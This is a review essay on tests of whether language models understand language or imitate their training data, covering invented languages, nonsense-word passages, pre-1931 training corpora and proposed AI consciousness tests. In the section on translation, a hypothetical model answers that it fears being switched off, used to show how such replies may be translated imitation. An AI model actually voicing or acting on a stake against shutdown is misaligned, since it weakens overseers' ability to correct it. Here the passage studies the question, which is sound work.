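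On the same six problems, the models' scores fell by an average of 8.6 points according to the paper's main text and 12.8 points according to an appendix. That is about three or about seven points more than people's scores fell, depending on which average is used. The reasoning models' scores fell only about as much as people's, so for these problems the trial gives no reason to think that reasoning models depended on familiar spelling more than a beginner would.

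The comparison is weak, though. Random guessing would have scored 9.2% on average, and only half of the participants did better than that. People's scores fell from 12.5 points above that level to 6.8, a loss of nearly half. The fall in human scores is of borderline statistical significance, passing the usual 5% threshold in only one of the researchers' two main analyses. The six problems were also meant for children between 10 and 14, while the link between a language's size and the models' fall appeared at the two hardest levels. People with olympiad training would be a better comparison at those levels.

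Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which may cut unfamiliar strings of letters into less useful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by making it read the puzzle language one letter at a time. Its score on the respelled problems fell from 0.050 to 0.035. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the model could hardly solve the problems even before the change.

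### A language with a grammar book

Respelling changes how a real language looks but not its grammar. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, went further and gave models Camlang, a language with a new grammar and vocabulary. Linguistics students from Cambridge and Oxford developed it by combining features of real languages in a way that no known language does. The vowels in a word have to match, as in Turkish, and some consonants change when certain elements attach to a word, as in Celtic languages.

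The model receives a grammar book and a dictionary of 1,511 entries, and answers multiple-choice questions that need only common sense. One question is *nosṇa müś ńer. meni myvá ghöt?*, which means "A child wants to survive. What does he need to do?" The right answer is *e ghöt*, "he needs to eat". The dictionary has no entry for *ńer* or *ghöt*. It lists "want" as *jer* and "need" as *xöt*, so the model has to undo the sound changes before looking the words up. Longer words are much harder to look up. *Lichéwcymyśür*, "when you are answering", has seven parts, none of which appears in its basic form.

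The test has 47 questions, each with six options, so guessing would get about 17% right. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the same questions in English, without the grammar book and dictionary. As a human comparison, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford answered the questions in Camlang and then in English.

| | English | Camlang | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics student | 91.5% | 87.2% | 4.3 |
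| GPT-5 | 95.7% | 46.8% | 48.9 |
| o3 | 97.9% | 46.8% | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.1% | 40.4% | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 21.3% | 68.1 |

These models had the full text of the grammar and dictionary in the prompt. GPT-5's score fell about 45 points more than the student's, a far larger difference than any in the trial with respelled problems. The small number of questions does not explain this, because GPT-5 answered 22 correctly, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the student was 40 points ahead.

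However, one student is a weak human baseline, particularly one who was studying linguistics and spent about 11 minutes on each question, while GPT-5 spent less than two. The result shows that the grammar book and dictionary contain enough information for a trained and patient reader, but it doesn't show how well people in general would do.

The English version is also an imperfect control. It shows that the questions are easy once a model understands them, but answering them in English does not require using a grammar book or working through a chain of sound changes. Some of the drop in performance must therefore come from this extra work, and some from the unfamiliarity of the language. Asking the same questions in Turkish, with a Turkish grammar and dictionary, would help to separate the two effects.

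When o3 had to search the grammar and dictionary with software tools instead of reading them in the prompt, its score fell from 46.8% to 27.7%. Liu and colleagues point out that searching for a changed form of a word will often find nothing, because the dictionary lists only basic forms.

### Right answers with the wrong grammar

A model can answer the question about the child without understanding the question's grammar, because anyone who recognises the words for "child", "survive" and "need" is likely to choose "eat". Liu and colleagues therefore read the explanations given with the correct answers and judged from each one whether the model had analysed the grammar correctly, understood the question and understood the options.

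Some of the correct answers were plainly guesses. GPT-4o used the search tools but failed to find the main words of the question about the child. It still chose the right option, saying it seemed "a simple and direct match". Every correct answer GPT-4o gave came with an explanation that was wrong on all three points.

The explanations from o3 are more revealing. In its 22 correct answers, o3 read the question's meaning correctly 16 times but analysed its grammar correctly only nine times. This is what one would expect from a model that looks up the words and guesses from common sense how they fit together. DeepSeek-R1 analysed the grammar correctly in just five of its 19 correct answers. GPT-5 did better, with a correct though sometimes incomplete analysis in 15 out of 22.

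By the strictest standard, which requires a correct and complete explanation on all three points, the student succeeded on 55% of the questions and GPT-5 on none. This standard understates GPT-5's performance, because in 20 of its 22 correct answers its reading of the options was correct but incomplete, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may leave out steps it does not need to write down. By a more lenient standard, which accepts gaps but not mistakes, the student succeeded on 68% and GPT-5 on 30%.

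The difference is still large and supports the view that a raw score can overstate how well a model has learned a language. But Liu and colleagues examined only correct answers, so their figures do not show whether GPT-5 got the other 25 questions wrong because it misunderstood the grammar, failed to find a word or made some other mistake. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

### Common and rare grammar

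If models depend on familiar text, they should have more trouble with grammatical patterns that are rare in the world's languages, even when those patterns are just as easy to describe. English puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object. Moving the verb to the end gives an order found in many languages, including Turkish and Japanese, while swapping the subject and the object gives a very rare one. Taguchi and Sproat (2026) observe in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* that neither change is harder in principle.

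They asked six models to rewrite 45 English sentences according to nine sets of grammatical rules. The models kept the English words but changed their order and attached labels for features such as tense and number. Under a verb-first rule, for example, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". Eight of the sets were loosely based on real languages. The ninth, which the researchers called "hard", combined several unusual features, including a word order with the object first and the verb last. The models applied the rules one feature at a time, because they had done poorly in early trials when given all the rules at once.

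Taguchi and Sproat measured error rates for word order and for the labels, then averaged the two. The average was 28 for the rules based on Welsh, which were the easiest, and 85 for the "hard" rules. Three of the models made no word-order mistakes with the rules based on Welsh and Arabic, both of which put the verb first and the subject second. Under the "hard" rules, GPT-4o-mini rendered "The children played in the park" as "park the in played children the", which is the English sentence backwards.

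The contrast between 28 and 85 exaggerates the effect of rarity because the "hard" rules are complicated as well as unusual. They require more labels, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. The comparison between common and uncommon word orders is more relevant, and it showed a modest effect. Whether a word order was common or uncommon had a correlation of 0.29 with word-order mistakes, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the error rate.

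When Taguchi and Sproat added a final step in which the model saw a summary of the grammar and four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rate fell from 54 to 15, GPT-5's fell from 46 to 35, and GPT-4o-mini's hardly improved. Gemini must have been able to apply most of the rules already, or four examples could not have helped it so much. The researchers conclude that the larger models mostly have the knowledge they need for this task but struggle more as the target becomes more unusual.

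### A conversation that no model finished

In these tests the model receives either a description of the language or translated examples. In *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues, 2025), models instead had to learn an invented language called Tinkatongue by chatting with a program and learning from its reactions. The program answered a valid sentence with *koro* and another sentence, and an invalid one with *moko lira bani*. The three models tested were all small, and none completed a four-sentence conversation within 100 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, with about a third of its sentences valid.

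This failure is much weaker evidence than the others. Tinkatongue has exactly 100 valid sentences, which the researchers fixed in advance, and no rule for forming new ones. The models' instructions specified that each sentence has three words and shares at least one word with the previous sentence, but many sentences that meet these conditions are not among the 100. Even a person with an excellent grasp of grammar would have to find the valid ones largely by trial and error.

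### Newer models

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest OpenAI model in the tests with respelled problems, Camlang and rare grammar. Khouja and colleagues concluded from scores below 0.5 that this kind of reasoning was still an open challenge even for the best models. Since then, models have become much better at olympiad problems.

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were new and absent from any training data. Members of the official jury graded the solutions under the same rules they used for students' work, without knowing which system had written which solution. They gave marks for explanations as well as answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among the 255 contestants; 70 was enough for a gold medal. Gemini 3.6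 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

All five problems used languages with very little text online, such as Iquito and Komnzo. Text that a model had read in these languages can hardly explain a gold-medal score, so most of the score must come from working out the rules from the problem sheet. Still, nine large models answered multiple-choice questions about the languages correctly 73% to 94% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Models that knew more also tended to solve more, but the correlation was moderate and may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

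To see how much this knowledge mattered, Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and the background information from the problems. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3 points on the automatic score and GPT 5.6 Sol lost 5.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 7.4. For each of the seven models, the change was small enough to be chance. But the test could easily have missed a real effect, since even a 10-point loss would fall within every model's margin of error. The loss was clearer on Yélî Dnye, one of the two languages in the set with detailed descriptions on Wikipedia, where the average score fell from 21 to 15.

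The jury also noticed that models sometimes gave contradictory explanations of the same pattern in different parts of a problem, whereas students tended to find one compact analysis that covered everything. The prompts may partly explain this, because they asked for a separate explanation each time. The rules that models failed to find were generally also difficult for students, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the problems rather than from what the models had read.

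Khouja and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores on two spellings of the same problem. A gold medal shows that a model scores highly on unfamiliar languages, but it does not measure that gap. Removing a language's name does not measure it either, because the words keep their spelling and a model can still recognise them. Models at the level of Claude Opus 4.8 may solve respelled problems as easily as the originals, or they may still do better in Japanese and Finnish than in disguised versions. The olympiad results also cannot show whether such models still do worse on improbable ciphers or lose half their score in Camlang. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both versions of each test.

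## The case that pattern matching and understanding are not rivals

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence in people as well as machines, so a model that matches patterns may still understand something. They reject the assumption, common in debates over these tests, that a model either matches patterns or understands. Their evidence is that language models can often recover much of the meaning of English passages after nonsense words replace most or all of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs).

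### Translating nonsense

The researchers call such passages "Jabberwockified", after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The follow-up study, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026), describes how a program separates each content word from its ending, replaces the word with a random English-like nonsense word, and puts the ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". The same nonsense word stands for the same English word throughout a passage. Punctuation, capitals, numerals and function words such as "the", "into" and "she" stay the same.

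The grammar of "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" shows that a male did something to a thing, but without context, he might have eaten a toasted bagel or bought a used book. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas put the sentence back into its passage, which was also full of nonsense words. Just before it, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". The man's zawk ended up "plonge to hers", and soon afterwards she "meetheed her zawk slarf".

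A reader can infer from the context that a "zawk" is probably a chair. A person can do something "up" with a zawk before going down. The man and the woman each have one, and his is positioned relative to hers. No single clue identifies a chair, but together they leave few alternatives, and a chair fits them much better than a bagel or a book. The model's translation was "He dragged a spare chair", and the original was "He dragged a second chair". It is unknown whether the model made the inference this way, and Lupyan and Yang admit they have only a vague idea of the mechanism.

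Another passage explains that US federal law overrides conflicting state law, and gives the example of a Massachusetts law on hearing aid labels. In one version, the word BLANK replaced every content word, so that the passage began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Google's Gemini 3 Pro recovered the legal principle and the name of the state, but wrote about cigarette packages instead of hearing aids. Nothing in the grammar indicates Massachusetts, so the model probably drew on its training data, perhaps this passage or an account of the 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising.

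### Recognising the text

A model could recognise a famous passage from its function words and then recite it. To rule this out, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used texts the models could not have seen, including the unpublished story with the chairs and a Reddit post from the day of the experiment. The post asked whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. In the model's translation, the writer asks whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The translation got the food and the country wrong, but it kept the apology for a basic question, the shopping trip, the taste at home, the belated look at the label and the conflicting advice. With a hint, the model moved the story to the Netherlands and wrote about smoked beef.

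The researchers scored each translation by its similarity to the original, up to a maximum of 1, using a measure much like the one Zimmerman and colleagues used for verbs but applied to whole passages. Lupyan and Yang used this measure to compare nine pairs of passages on the same topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The passages from training sources scored 0.69 on average and those from student essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs could easily be too few to detect a real effect.

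A new text can still have familiar content. One of the essays describes the film *In the Mood for Love*, whose main character, Chow Mo-wan, moves into an apartment with his wife. The nonsense version calls him "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", and the model translated this as "Chow". The model had never seen the essay, and grammar alone could not identify the name, so it must have recognised the film or made a very lucky guess. The essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored 0.54.

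Models do recite text they were trained on. The opening of *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, and the model restored the narrator's name, Philip Pirrip, from "Phelve" and "Strizz". A program that stored the novel and searched it for a matching sequence of function words could do the same, although Lupyan and Yang think this should be impossible for a stochastic parrot, even one that has read the novel. The new passages are therefore better evidence.

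### Which clues carry the meaning

For their main test, Lupyan and Yang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a set of 150 passages from fiction, screenplays and podcast transcripts. Its translations scored 0.59 on average when compared with their originals. As a baseline, they compared each translation with a different original of the same genre, which gave 0.43. So the translations contained more than the typical content of their genre.

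The researchers then removed more clues. Scores fell when they also turned auxiliary verbs such as "must" into nonsense, or both auxiliaries and prepositions. Scores also fell when they put everything in lower case and removed the numerals, or stripped out most of the punctuation. Passages with a larger share of function words were easier to translate. These words seem to form what the researchers call a "semantic fingerprint", which narrows down what a passage can be about.

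Replacing every content word with BLANK made no difference to the average score, although the results varied more. This surprised the researchers, because the BLANK version hides which words recur. In the story with the chairs, a reader could no longer tell that three of the gaps stand for the same thing. Repetition helps with individual words in the ordinary nonsense version, but a passage evidently contains enough other clues to make up for losing it.

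The scores are hard to interpret, however. Lupyan and Yang warn that in the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist and few correct details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details. The average of 0.59 lies in that range. In one example, the original passage describes an old mare grazing in a sunny hillside pasture, while a translation that scored 0.64 describes a young person playing by a path. The translation preserves the shape of the sentence and some of the movement, but a reader would not learn that the passage is about a horse.

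### Patterns in people

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain the results with construction grammar, a theory that the linguist Adele Goldberg set out in 1995. According to this theory, people learn a language as a large stock of patterns. Some are fixed, like "kick the bucket". Others have gaps, like "to jog ___ memory", which can be filled by "her" but not "envelope's". The most abstract are sentence templates, such as the one shared by "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". Anyone who knows the template can tell that "whemeed her a naif of phrave" probably describes giving somebody something.

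If understanding a sentence consists partly of fitting such patterns together, "it only matches patterns" is a poor objection to a model. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas add that people often reason by matching patterns even when a strict rule is available. Nearly all the adults in Lupyan's studies could define an even number, yet some thought numbers like 798 were odd. A calculator applies its rule regardless of the digits, but few people would say it understands numbers because of that.

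Models translate these passages far better than people do, and nobody knows why, which weakens the comparison with people. Still, people can do more than they might expect. In an earlier study by De Luca and Lupyan, 38% of participants who had read a 600-word nonsense story once correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". None of those who had not read the story chose it.

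The other weakness is that, according to the follow-up, only reasoning models succeed at the task, while base models cannot do it at all and models with further training on instructions do it badly. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas stress that models can do it without special training, and compare it to reading a blurred word, which a skilled reader does at a glance. But a reasoning model can test a translation and replace it if it does not fit, which is more like solving a crossword. The procedure may still consist of matching patterns, but the results do not show that patterns learned from predicting text are enough.

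### What the nonsense leaves in place

Like an enciphered language, a Jabberwockified passage keeps ordinary English grammar, and it usually describes an ordinary situation in a familiar genre. A model can therefore still use much of what it learned in training. Camlang, by contrast, also has a new grammar.

Success on these passages shows skill in using structure but does not establish independence from the training data, and the mistakes suggest reliance on that data. The translations had cigarette packages in place of hearing aids, and MSG in place of a Dutch bacon that few English speakers have heard of. The best predictor of whether GPT-5.1 would translate a nonsense word correctly was how common the original word is in English. Similarly, GPT-4 decoded ciphers better when the hidden message was probable.

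Researchers can separate structure from word meaning more strictly by changing a model's training data. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trains one model on ordinary English and another on a version with randomly replaced content words, then compares how well each predicts the kind of text it was trained on. A small difference may suggest that the models rely mainly on structure. A model trained only on the nonsense version could learn how English sentences fit together, but it would learn nothing about chairs and could not translate "zawk". The models that Lupyan and his colleagues tested had learned both sentence structure and word meaning.

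### When every success counts as imitation

Someone who thinks that models only imitate could accept all these results and say that the imitation is more abstract than expected. Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a newsletter essay from the week the first study appeared, similarly argues that a model can fill in blanks statistically without thinking, and that the human-written prompt supplies the structure. The prompt does supply the structure, but it contains neither "chair" nor "Massachusetts", so the model must have contributed something.

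*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that anyone who argues that a model cannot understand because it only predicts tokens risks committing what it calls the Redescription Fallacy. The fallacy is to deny that a system has some capacity merely because its workings can also be described in humbler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. To avoid the fallacy, the argument has to include a reason why a token predictor cannot understand. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) add in *Deflating Deflationism* that "it predicts the next token" is true whatever a model writes, so it doesn't help predict which tasks the model will fail.

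In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a general trap with three parts. A person is already committed to the view that some kind of being lacks an ability. The being then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The person reclassifies that evidence as imitation, and no further evidence could change that judgment.

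Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poetry in 1773. Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because his verdict depended on who wrote the poetry. Gilestro compares only the form of the argument, not the wrongs involved.

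If "real understanding" makes no difference to anything observable, no test result can be evidence for or against it. The likelihood ratio is always 1, whether the model translates one sentence or a million.

Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds and would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. He accepts several kinds of scepticism as legitimate, including doubts about whether a model's words connect to the world, provided sceptics say what evidence would bear on their doubts.

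He counts continued use of the "stochastic parrot" description as an example of the trap. That is fair to people who describe each new success as more elaborate parroting, but not to everyone who uses the phrase. The claim about mechanism predicts failures, so evidence can count against it. The claim about meaning does not predict test scores, and Bender and Koller already accept that models learn form, as Cybernetic Forests points out.

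Those who think pattern matching is part of understanding also need to name a result that would surprise them. If they take a success to show the power of pattern matching, and a failure to show only that models make mistakes as people do, then no result counts against their view.

### Naming the level of pattern

The imitation hypothesis becomes testable once someone specifies which patterns the model is supposed to match. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines one kind of pattern matching exactly. Suppose a model learns to answer strings of three symbols. In its training data, ABE and CDE have the same answer, and AB and CD never lead to different answers in the same context. A pattern matcher may then treat AB and CD as interchangeable. If it has also seen that the answer to ABF is Q, it can answer Q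 to CDF, which it has never seen. The researchers call the set of inputs a learner can reach through such swaps the coverage of the training data. On their definition, any reliable success outside the coverage requires some other mechanism.

They trained small models on tasks of this type, with answers taken from randomly filled tables. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about one in 50, which is chance. No learner could have done better, because each of these questions depended on a random table entry that the training data never revealed.

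Their prediction about the amount of training data was riskier. They proved that, when the number of symbols *n* is large, the number of examples a pattern matcher needs grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*, where *k* is the number of shared contexts the matcher requires before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. For *k* = 2, the predicted exponent is 2.25 and the measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as many examples. The measured exponent hardly changed in models about 20 times larger. A much lower exponent would have been evidence of another mechanism, such as noticing that the order of two symbols makes no difference.

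This calculation requires a complete list of the training inputs, which outsiders do not have for GPT-5.1 or Gemini. But rougher hypotheses about the Jabberwockified passages also lead to different predictions.

| What the model relies on | What it should recover | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stored passages | Only texts in its training data | New passages scored 0.61, known ones 0.69 |
| Typical content of a genre | Nothing specific to the passage | 0.59 against the true original, 0.43 against another text |
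| Grammar alone | Roles such as "doer" and "thing", but no particular words | Often the particular words too, such as "chair" |
| Grammar combined with knowledge of typical situations | The situation, with common details in place of rare ones | Cigarettes for hearing aids, MSG for Dutch bacon |

The results count against the first three hypotheses as complete explanations. They don't rule out the fourth, which describes both a kind of pattern matching and much of what a person would do with the same passage. The fourth could still be wrong. If models replaced common details with rare ones as often as the reverse, knowledge of typical situations would not explain their mistakes.

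## The case for controlling the training data instead

Chang and colleagues made their own training data, so they could work out which questions their models should be able to answer. Some researchers want similar control in tests of language models. They think that even with a strange prompt, nobody can tell whether an answer is imitation without knowing what text the model learned from. They would therefore choose the training data before asking the questions. Searching an existing training set for the test material is a weaker precaution, because finding the text does not undo its effect on the model.

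### The translation argument

An invented language changes the words of a question and its answer, but not necessarily what they are about. For example, the small language in which *mip* means "dog" and the verb comes first could also include *nalu* ("fear"), *ke* ("you"), *vo* ("I") and *dorit* ("being switched off"). If a tester explains these words to a model and asks *Nalu ke dorit?* ("Do you fear being switched off?"), the model might answer *Nalu vo dorit* ("I fear being switched off").

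Even without copying that string from anywhere, the model could have produced it by imitation in three steps. It translates the question into English, produces the reply that such a question tends to get in English text, and translates that reply back. Computers that fear being switched off are common in English science fiction. Tests like dan-1 measure the skill needed for the first and third steps. The tester cares about the second step, which is the same as if the whole exchange had been in English. If the model claims to be afraid in 70% of English conversations and translates correctly 90% of the time, it will produce *Nalu vo dorit* about 63% of the time, regardless of why it claims to be afraid in English.

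The same goes for value judgements and plans. If a model has to say in the new language whether lying to a dying friend is wrong, or what it would do first if it ran a power station, it can translate an opinion or a plan from English. Translating "Dogs sleep" is a different kind of task, because the prompt contains everything that makes *tasu mipro* the right answer. The answer to what a model fears isn't in any prompt, so it has to come from somewhere else, and the training data are the obvious source.

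Models rely on skills they already have when a prompt calls for them. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports that a trained model can translate between English and Spanish after seeing a few sentences with their translations, although so few examples cannot fully specify how to translate. It also acknowledges that models seem to do some real learning from prompts.

The reply about fear may not be imitation, since a model that really feared being switched off could translate its fear in the same three steps. But if a model that feels fear and a model that imitates it give the same answers, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a tester who wants to tell them apart has to change the training text about frightened computers.

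### Text from before computers

A simple way to keep a subject out of the training data is to use only text older than the subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained this way in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. The text should contain no Python, so the model cannot write a working Python program by copying one from its training data.

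To test this, the researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Vintage models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

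The researchers' best example is a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contains the function that encodes a message, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. The model repeated the encoding line, changing only the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. An exact copy would have encoded the message again instead of decoding it. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

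But a model can easily get credit for a lucky mistake. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, which is enough to get credit. The line has three plus or minus signs, and only reversing the first turns it into a decoder. A model that merely copied the line, but reversed one of the three signs at random in 5% of attempts on average, would write the decoder at least once in 100 attempts about 81% of the time. The post does not give the model's success rate on this problem, which would help distinguish luck from understanding.

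Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of training computation. Unlike most matched controls, this one keeps the problem the same and changes the training data. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

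The twins' training data differs in quality as well as subject matter, because all the old text had to be scanned, and scanning introduces errors. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of the vintage model's weakness may therefore come from garbled spelling. A model trained on clean web text without computer code would be a closer comparison for the Python test.

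Old text is also hard to keep free of new text. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. The researchers filtered out documents containing anachronistic n-grams, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A model's stated cutoff date therefore doesn't prove that its training data contains nothing later. This matters more for a test about the 1930s than for the Python test, since an editor's footnote is much likelier to mention Roosevelt than to contain a program.

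Measuring how much a text surprises a model gives only a rough check for leaked later documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares vintage models by bits per byte, a measure related to perplexity that counts surprise per byte of text instead of per token. The base version of talkie needs 1.14 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for text from after it, a rise of 41%. For TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, the rise is 30%. Later text is clearly harder for both models to predict, but a few leaked documents about Roosevelt would barely change these averages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, uses a finer check based on long historical annals arranged by year, so testers can look for a change at the cutoff within one type of writing.

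Other projects vary the cutoff date of the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of pre-1918 Polish, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models in such a family could show what a model gains from a particular period's text. Teaching a modern model to write like somebody from the past does not allow this comparison, because the model keeps its modern knowledge.

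The other limitation is model size. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. There was no sign of a release by early December. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. This method may therefore be unable to test abilities that appear only in much stronger models.

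### Models that have seen only letters

Researchers who want to know exactly how far a question is from the training data can write all of the data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. "Shift" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer. This step is a small version of the chain of thought that large models write.

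| Pairs in the training data | Pair in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% |
| All pairs except the one in the test | Rotate, rotate | 0.01% |
| Shift, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% |
| Shift, shift | Rotate, rotate | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like structured reasoning can be a mirage that vanishes outside the training distribution. The two zeros are poor evidence for this because the model could not have learned from its training data what "rotate" means. Chang and colleagues' random tables also required information that was missing from the training data.

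The score of 0.01% is more informative, and so are the mistakes. One model had seen every pair of operations except two shifts. When tested on two shifts, it always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost never got the answer right. According to the researchers, it followed the most similar pair it knew, a shift and then a rotation. Starting from ABCD, it would correctly write NOPQ, but then rotate that to OPQN instead of shifting it back to ABCD. Another model had seen only a shift followed by a rotation and was tested on the reverse order. Its answers were all correct, but its intermediate strings were all wrong. It had evidently performed the operations in the old order, which happens to give the same result. Because the researchers knew what each model had seen, they could trace mistakes to their source, which nobody can do with GPT-5.

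It is less clear whether the models failed to reason. When the training data has no examples of two shifts in a row, every shift that comes first is followed by a rotation. "Do what the second label indicates" and "after a shift, always rotate" fit those data equally well, and the model learned the wrong one. With only two operations, little in the data favoured the general rule. The researchers also found that a model quickly learned an unseen kind of problem when it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. They see this as a sign that models need similar patterns in their data, but a few examples would also be enough to eliminate the wrong rule.

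The paper offers a theorem in support, which bounds a model's average error on a test:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average error on the n training examples, B is the largest possible error on one example, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a test consists entirely of inputs that could never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so the bound then holds for every model, including a perfect one. Failure on unfamiliar inputs is therefore consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it.

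Results from small models may not hold for large ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, reports that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. A small model might therefore lack the ability that an invented language tests. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends when they trained Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion) further on the letter problems. These results weaken this concern, but the original training data of Llama 3 and Qwen3 is unknown, a problem the experiment was meant to avoid. The researchers also accept that letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language.

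The narrow training data seems to be a bigger problem than the size of the models. Even a very large model trained on two operations would not have needed to learn how to follow a new instruction. Models like talkie have learned from a much wider range of text, but nobody can inspect all 260 billion of talkie's training tokens.

### A machine that has not read about consciousness

Controlling the training data matters most for questions with no known answer to check against, and consciousness is the leading example. Chatbots sometimes write that they have feelings. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* gives the usual explanation, which is that people and science-fiction machines both claim to be conscious, so a model trained on those claims will produce similar ones.

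In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test, developed with Edwin Turner, that is meant to rule out imitation. Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2020). The tester asks an AI about ideas that people grasp easily because they are conscious, such as life after death or two people swapping bodies. One sample question is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" The AI must be "boxed in", meaning that its developers deny it internet access and keep it from learning too much about the world, especially about consciousness and neuroscience. If it then handles the questions fluently, the best explanation is supposed to be that it knows consciousness from its own case. Failing the test doesn't show that an AI lacks consciousness, since a human infant would fail too.

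Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that the AI has to know what "survive" means to understand the sample question, and needs words such as "sad" or "afraid" to give the kind of answer that would count. Testers have to find an "epistemic sweet spot", where the AI knows enough to follow a story about two people swapping jobs but not enough to fake an understanding of one about swapping bodies. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake of argument that such a spot exists.

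Their main objection is that the test has an "audience problem". People who want the test worry that a machine could talk convincingly about consciousness through a mechanism that does not produce it. Boxing in the machine does not change how it works. It might still say that deletion would make it sad because it associates not surviving with death, and death with sadness. Anyone who thought such a mechanism could operate without experience should still think so after the test, and the test is unnecessary for anyone who never had that worry.

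This argument is convincing against someone who doubts that silicon, or a certain kind of program, can be conscious. It is less convincing against someone whose only worry is that the machine copied its statements from human writing, and Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for an exception if the original worry is specific enough. A perfectly boxed-in machine would remove that worry because it could not have copied a description of experience, though it could still have built one from the words the testers had to teach it.

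### What a filter would have to remove

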